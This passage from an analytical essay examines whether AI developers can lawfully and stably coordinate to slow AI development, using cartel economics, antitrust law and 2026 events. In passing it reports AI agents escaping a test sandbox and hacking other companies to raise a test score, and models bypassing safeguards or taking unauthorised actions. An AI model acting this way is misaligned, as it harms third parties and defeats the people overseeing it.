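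By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, which had until 14 or 15 October to respond. The court had not certified a class and had set the first case conference for 23 December 2026. Even a weak case could affect a slowdown if it gets past the early stages, because the plaintiffs could then demand the companies' internal documents about their safety talks.

### The waiver debate

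Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

The administration's first public reaction to Amodei's request was hostile. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and named no company. The administration later called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article described the exemption they wanted as broad, though Amodei had asked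 for a narrow one.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official was more open to safety collaborations, saying enforcers needed to hear more about them before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU antitrust chief held that competition is itself a safeguard. The models in which developers cut more corners as competitors are added suggest the opposite, but they leave out the benefit of having several independent developers who can expose one another's failures.

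In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow down for safety need special protection. Most of the answers, published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that weighing safety against lost competition might be unlawful after *Professional Engineers*, and that agencies have no expertise in it. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers' own incentives had already failed to keep the public safe.

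Antitrust agencies could easily provide guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a specific plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument over a waiver.

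But guidance from the two agencies doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who, Felstead notes, can bring their own cases. The four subscribers could still have sued if the Justice Department had approved the companies' talks. Guidance therefore reduces the legal risk of an agreement but doesn't remove it, and a company weighing a pause that would cost it billions may want more protection.

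### Pausing because a rival has paused

Developers might be able to avoid liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act by holding back without an agreement. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company may lawfully watch its competitors and respond to what they do. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court ruled that the case should be dismissed because the facts they alleged showed only parallel behaviour, which each company might have chosen alone.

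By the same argument, if one developer publicly pauses and another then decides it can pause too, neither has broken the law. Each could also bring in its own evaluators and publish their findings, which would give rivals some of the monitoring that an agreement would provide.

The repeated-game test does not require a contract, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves without one. The pricing experiments are less encouraging, because groups of four sellers had to exchange messages to keep prices up. The law therefore most clearly protects restraint without communication, which worked worst in those experiments.

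Public statements might replace some private messages, but they bring back the legal risk. An agreement can be implied, and "we will stop if you stop" sounds like an offer. The subscribers' lawsuit partly tests how much companies can say in public before a court finds that they have made a deal.

### What illegality does to a deal

Besides being unenforceable in court, a cartel's quotas expose its members to fines. The base example (C = 10, D = 15, P = 6) had a threshold of 0.56. Suppose each member faces a 10% chance every year of a fine of 20 while the deal lasts. If the members resume the deal after any fine, this costs each of them 2 a year on average. C falls to 8, and D falls to 13 because a member that cheats can be fined too. The threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71.

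If a member that reports the deal escapes the fine, as Daimler did, D returns to 15 while C remains 8, and the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. Waiving fines for informers makes cheating more attractive and gives members another reason to distrust one another.

An AI slowdown that breaks antitrust law would suffer in the same way, and its members have less profit to lose. In the example with C = 10 and P = 12, both firms preferred restraint once racing brought a yearly chance of disaster of about 2.2%. If lawsuits cost each firm 2 a year under restraint, that threshold rises to about 5.6%. Firms that would otherwise hold back because of a moderate danger might therefore race.

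Leniency would matter less if developers announced their slowdown publicly, because there would be no secret for an informer to reveal. But public announcements also give plaintiffs evidence, as Anthropic and the other defendants have found.

### What a legal duty adds

Congress could make restraint compulsory, which would remove most of the antitrust problem and give the agreement an outside enforcer. Developers could ask for this together even without a waiver, since the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that joint lobbying for a law does not violate the Sherman Act. The choice of legal form affects more than the risk of a lawsuit:

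| Legal position | Can developers negotiate terms? | What a breach costs | Does it bind developers that stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that breaks antitrust law | Only at the risk of treble damages | Retaliation by rivals | No |
| Separate pauses without an agreement | No | Rivals resume work | No |
| Agreement under an exemption | Yes, within its limits | Contract damages and retaliation | No |
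| Statutory duty | They can lobby, but Congress decides | Fines and court orders | Yes, within the country |

A duty also takes away the punishment on which a cartel relies. If one developer breaks the law, its rivals may not lawfully race in reply, so the regulator has to supply all the deterrence. Suppose the deal pays 10 a year at a discount factor of 0.9, and breaking it earns 15 in the first year plus an even chance of a lead worth 500. A cheat that fails to win the lead returns to the deal, because the law still binds everyone. Cheating is then worth

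15 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 100) = 285

and keeping the deal is worth 100. Fines alone would have to average 185, more than eighteen years of profit, and the regulator would have to collect them from a company that might by then dominate its market. If the regulator could stop nine out of ten otherwise successful breaches before they produced a lead, cheating would be worth 123 and an average fine of 23 would be enough. Inspections and the power to halt a training run therefore matter more than the size of the fine.

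That power is an advantage over a pausing agreement, which a developer could breach if it were willing to pay the penalty. But it works only if the regulator finds the breach in time and the forbidden work is defined in a way a court can apply. Both conditions were easy to meet for broadcast advertising but would be hard to meet for research on algorithms.

The law has occasionally backed limits on commodity production too, so the difference from cartels is one of degree. From the early 1930s the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, limited how much oil each well in Texas could produce. Producers in the East Texas field ignored the limits so widely that the governor sent in troops in 1931, and in 1935 Congress banned interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits. The limits then helped keep prices up until 1972, when demand had caught up with capacity and the commission let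 wells run at full rate. With legal enforcement, the restraint lasted far longer than many private cartels do.

An American duty to pace AI would not bind developers in China, whereas state and federal law could reach every oil well in Texas. Texas producers under the limits also eventually faced competition from cheap foreign oil, and the federal government restricted imports from 1959. Doctorow's prediction that an AI slowdown would require a ban on Chinese models fits that precedent.

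### Whom a legal duty would protect

Critics of a slowdown can also cite the Texas limits. The official purpose of the limits was to prevent waste of a natural resource, and this was partly genuine, since uncontrolled drilling did ruin oilfields. But the limits also kept prices up for producers. A law with a sincere safety motive can likewise protect the companies that asked for it.

Ferguson's suspicion and the "moat-digging" charge both rest on this possibility, as does Hanley and Rao's description of the exemption request as a ruse. Large developers can afford auditors, lawyers and secure data centres more easily than a new company can. A law can also help incumbents without imposing a licensing fee. The ban on television cigarette advertising took away the quickest way for a company to introduce a new brand to smokers.

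Whether AI incumbents would benefit from a law depends on which activities it restricts. A cap on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and let smaller companies grow until they reached it. Requiring a licence to train any model would burden small companies most. Freezing each developer at its present level would protect the leader. Critics who say every slowdown protects incumbents overlook the cap, but their worry is reasonable when supporters ask for "regulation" without saying which kind.

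Restraint that protected incumbents would probably be more stable among the companies themselves, because the leaders would earn more under it and lobby to keep it. But excluded companies and their customers would have a reason to fight for repeal. Followers would be less opposed to a cap that let them catch up, but the leaders would lose their advantage and have more to gain from breaking the law or weakening it.

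## What AI developers have said and done about restraint

Congress has not ordered AI developers to slow down or exempted agreements to do so from antitrust law. As a result, each act of restraint so far has involved only one company, acting either by choice or on the government's orders.

### The 2023 letter that no laboratory followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". No laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

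The signatories named no inspector and had no way to penalise a company that ignored them, so a developer that paused had no reason to expect others to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea for a different reason, arguing that a pause then "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer below the safety threshold faces no danger yet, so it gains nothing by holding back.

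### Safety policies with a way out

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. These are promises to the public, and they mostly concern safeguards, not speed. All three companies wrote in conditions that depend on their rivals:

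| Policy | What loosens the promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do less | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
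| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic loses its lead | Until then, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |

Under its clause, OpenAI would loosen its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

The first three clauses look a little like the retaliation that holds a cartel together, but they make a weak threat. A cartel member that retaliates by overproducing cuts the cheat's profit, whereas a developer that retaliates by weakening its safeguards hurts the cheat only by raising the shared danger. A rival that skipped the safeguards has already shown that it doesn't fear that danger much.

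In its February revision, by contrast, Anthropic promised to delay a dangerous model until it had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", but only while it remained ahead. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

Under the revised policy, Anthropic could lose its lead by waiting but would not have to fall behind. With a lead of two months, it would wait two months at most. If every developer adopted the same clause, only the leader would wait, and it could resume as soon as the second company caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the second company would then slow down too, but the February clause doesn't require this.

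### Asking for the option to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By 4 June, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, argued that developers would need to verify that rivals had stopped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. They warned that without global coordination, a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that they also compared the idea to the regulation of nuclear weapons.

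In a report published a day earlier, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI. The two positions are similar, but neither company had offered to slow down first. Anthropic's offer depended on verification that didn't exist, and OpenAI left the decision to governments.

The US government did restrain both companies that summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported in July. These are the clearest cases of restraint with an outside enforcer. But they limited who could use finished models and didn't stop anyone from training new ones.

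On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

The employees' statement calling for tools to slow AI down, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week later. Its signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

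Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that by the first evening 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz also noted that SpaceX, which now runs xAI, was conspicuously absent. The percentages are rough because they rely on LinkedIn for workforce sizes, and signing was easier at a company whose chief executive had already signed. Still, worried staff give a company another reason to honour an agreement, because some of them might resign or speak out if it cheated.

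### The first pauses

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the July statement for these pauses. The incidents are a simpler explanation, since each company had its own accident to investigate and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. Similar accidents can lead two companies to pause at about the same time, just as rising costs can lead two sellers to raise prices at the same time.

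Customers lost little, since both companies released new models in the same week that Anthropic disclosed its pause. The pauses mainly disrupted the companies' research schedules. Both companies asked METR to review the incidents, but such a review doesn't verify a pause, so rivals had only each company's word that training had stopped.

OpenAI also installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes when a model does something worrying, and pauses the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than case-by-case decisions.

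### The September essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since around the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

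The plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to reach a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

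Other AI leaders responded quickly to Amodei's call. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also backed the call. None of them announced a speed, a limit or a date.

Rivals matched only the one specific promise, which was to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, about two months after Altman's reply. This is modest evidence that developers will reciprocate when a commitment is specific and visible. But admitting evaluators doesn't slow research, so developers give up far less by matching that promise than by matching a pause.

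The administration had already rejected a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was pointing to the outsider problem found in Doctorow's account and in the models.

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, eight days after Altman's reply, because a research model had got around security safeguards and gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, during the pause. A training halt can therefore leave sales untouched for at least a couple of weeks.

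### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (webindia123, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

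On 3 December the companies and the administration's task force agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. By the end of December each company is to set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a plan and schedule for introducing technical safeguards. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum internal rules for those safeguards in force, and it will try to convene independent directors to check whether it has kept its promises.

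None of these promises limits training, research or release, so the Accord resembles a cartel that has hired inspectors without setting quotas. The companies haven't fixed a date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and a company pays no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

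The Accord could still make a later slowdown easier, since an auditor who already knows a company's systems would need less time to check a limit on training. But each company hires its own auditor. The mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme could apply the same test to all of them. Six auditors checking six sets of internal standards could all report full compliance even if one company moved much faster than the rest.

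Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions that Washington might also turn the Accord into law. At the signing, however, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January wasn't good enough, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails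 in new essay*.

This is the most costly voluntary act so far. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The formula that puts the cost of a one-year halt at about 13% of OpenAI's value gives about 1.6% for a six-week delay to all future growth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the spring, so it would lose about $15 billion by this estimate. That is probably too high, since the company can keep selling and improving its existing models during the delay.

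Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, after dipping below their offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The shares may have risen for other reasons, such as the prospect of regulation that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals.

The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior capability leads. Moving staff is harder to undo quickly than postponing a training run.

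Amodei also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. He wants a law that would impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer.

Häggström (2026) calls the promise inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and assumes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI can build its own successors. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

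Even 84 days overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a team using the old model for 14 days does work that would take about 9.3 days with the new one, so it loses less than 5 days. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the team loses about 9 days. A fixed wait therefore slows developers more when their models improve faster, which is useful in a speed limit, but the effect of a 14-day wait is small.

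On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). They did not announce a delay like Anthropic's alongside it. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

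### Who paid, who could check and who followed

| Act | Who bore the cost | Who could check | Whether rivals matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, August | OpenAI, in research time | OpenAI only | Anthropic also paused, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic's pause of several weeks, summer | Anthropic, in research time | Anthropic only | OpenAI also paused, after its own breach |
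| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, in research time | OpenAI only | No |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic, and customers who wait longer for the next model | METR staff inside the company | Not by early December |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, in research speed | METR staff, if they can see how researchers use new models | Not by early December |

METR's staff could easily tell whether Anthropic had started a huge pretraining run. They would have more trouble telling whether it had waited before using a new model for research, because the model can help in many small ways, such as suggesting an experiment.

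No binding agreement among AI developers to slow down has yet taken effect, so there is no record of compliance. For cartels, economists can compare quotas with actual sales, date the breaches and see whether members punished them. The lack of known breaches in AI doesn't show that developers would comply, because there has been no agreement to breach. A rival that didn't match Anthropic's delay didn't defect, because it had promised nothing.

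These acts of restraint show that a developer will sometimes stop for a few weeks without an agreement. They were all shorter than the usual time gap between American frontier companies, so none tested what a developer does after losing the lead because of its restraint.

### Whether danger or advantage drives the restraint

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf says every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, because governments would require other companies to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent when the company they inspect could offer them much better-paid jobs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

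The timing of Anthropic's share sale has also drawn criticism. Anthropic filed a draft for its listing in early June, according to The Decoder, at about the time it called for the option to pause. It went public on 19 November, and Amodei revealed the training delay eleven days later. Karpf points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Postponing the sale would have been a stronger signal than any essay. But a company that cared only about its share price would not normally tell new investors that its next model would be late. The two companies' first pauses also came while both were preparing to sell shares.

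Either worry about AI or commercial interest could explain the change in Amodei's position. Between January and September, AI began to speed up its own development and agents broke into other companies, which gave a worried executive reason to change course. Over the same months Anthropic's revenue grew enormously, and a company that has just moved ahead gains more from a slowdown than one that is catching up.

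Anthropic's defenders can point to acts that cost it money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claims that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. People inside the company also evidently believe in the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left in September, calling its race with OpenAI a gamble with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Coxon left, however, because this belief had changed too little of what the company did.

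Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

Statements alone can't settle whether a developer is motivated mainly by concern about danger or by the pursuit of advantage. Suppose an observer initially considers the two equally likely. If a developer concerned about danger would endorse a slowdown 90% of the time and one seeking advantage would do so 80% of the time, an endorsement raises the probability of the first motive only to 53%. If the first would delay a major training run half the time and the second a fifth of the time, a delay raises it to 71%. These numbers are invented, but the results differ because a developer seeking advantage gives up less by endorsing a slowdown than by delaying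 a run.

The most obvious test of a developer's motives, whether it keeps holding back after a rival overtakes it, would give an ambiguous result. A company seeking advantage would resume at once, but a sincerely worried one might too, if it thought that the rival would cause the disaster anyway or that its own models were safer. Tan's model and Anthropic's February clause both allow for that possibility.

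Other conduct would separate the motives better:

- **The shape of the rule a developer asks for.** A cap that let followers catch up would cost the leader its position, and a freeze would protect it. Amodei wants pacing that does not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which points towards advantage. The proposed legal wait would bind the leading developers first, which points the other way.
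- **What its lobbyists ask for.** Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory audits in several states. In the November essay Amodei wrote that a federal law should generally not stop states from going further, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking capture would want both protections, so lobbying that matched the essay would be good evidence of sincerity.
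- **How it treats inspectors who criticise it.** Anthropic could end METR's access. A developer moved by danger would keep the inspectors on after a damaging report.
- **Whether it restrains itself when nobody is watching.** The public knows about the pauses and the delay because the companies announced them. An evaluator who found unannounced restraint in a company's records would have better evidence than any press release.

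### Why mixed motives matter for stability

A developer that cares about harm to the public is easier to hold to a deal. With C = 10, D = 15, P = 12 and a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that counts only its own lost profits keeps the deal if racing brings a yearly chance of disaster of at least 2.6%. For a firm that also counts the public's loss in a disaster as 100, equal to the value of its own business under the deal, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. At a risk of 2%, the second firm would sign and the first would refuse, so one developer's concern for the public isn't enough to secure the deal.

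Rivals also have to guess each other's motives. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be sincere, and so certain to hold back, or an opportunist who would hold back only 20% of the time, it puts the chance that the rival holds back at 60%. In the yearly example, the required chance was 36% when the risk of disaster was 5%, and 76% when the risk was 3%, so 60% is enough in the first case but not in the second. Charges of regulatory capture can therefore weaken an agreement, even if they are false, by making rivals expect less restraint from one another.

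Self-interest can also support restraint. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and competitors then adopt the practice to avoid losing people. Suppose this goodwill is worth 3 a year to a developer that holds back. In the deal above, C then rises from 10 to 13, and the agreement, which had failed at every discount factor, holds at discount factors above 2/3.

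But much of that goodwill depends on a company standing out from its rivals. Once every developer has adopted the practice, no recruit will choose one company over another because of it, and C falls back towards 10. A company could still lose goodwill by being the first to drop the practice, but at a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting loss would have to exceed 2.3 a year to outweigh the gain from cheating. The race to the top probably works well for practices that require little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators, and less well for giving up months of progress.

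The motive for restraint also determines which event would break an agreement. Danger can affect several developers at once, and after the summer's incidents OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training without a deal. Restraint motivated by danger may fade if a year passes without another accident. Restraint motivated by advantage suits whichever developer is ahead. In the earlier example of a freeze, the leader needed far less patience than the trailing firm to keep the deal. If the lead changed hands, for instance because one company's algorithms improved faster under the same limits, the developer that had asked for the slowdown might be the first to want it to end.
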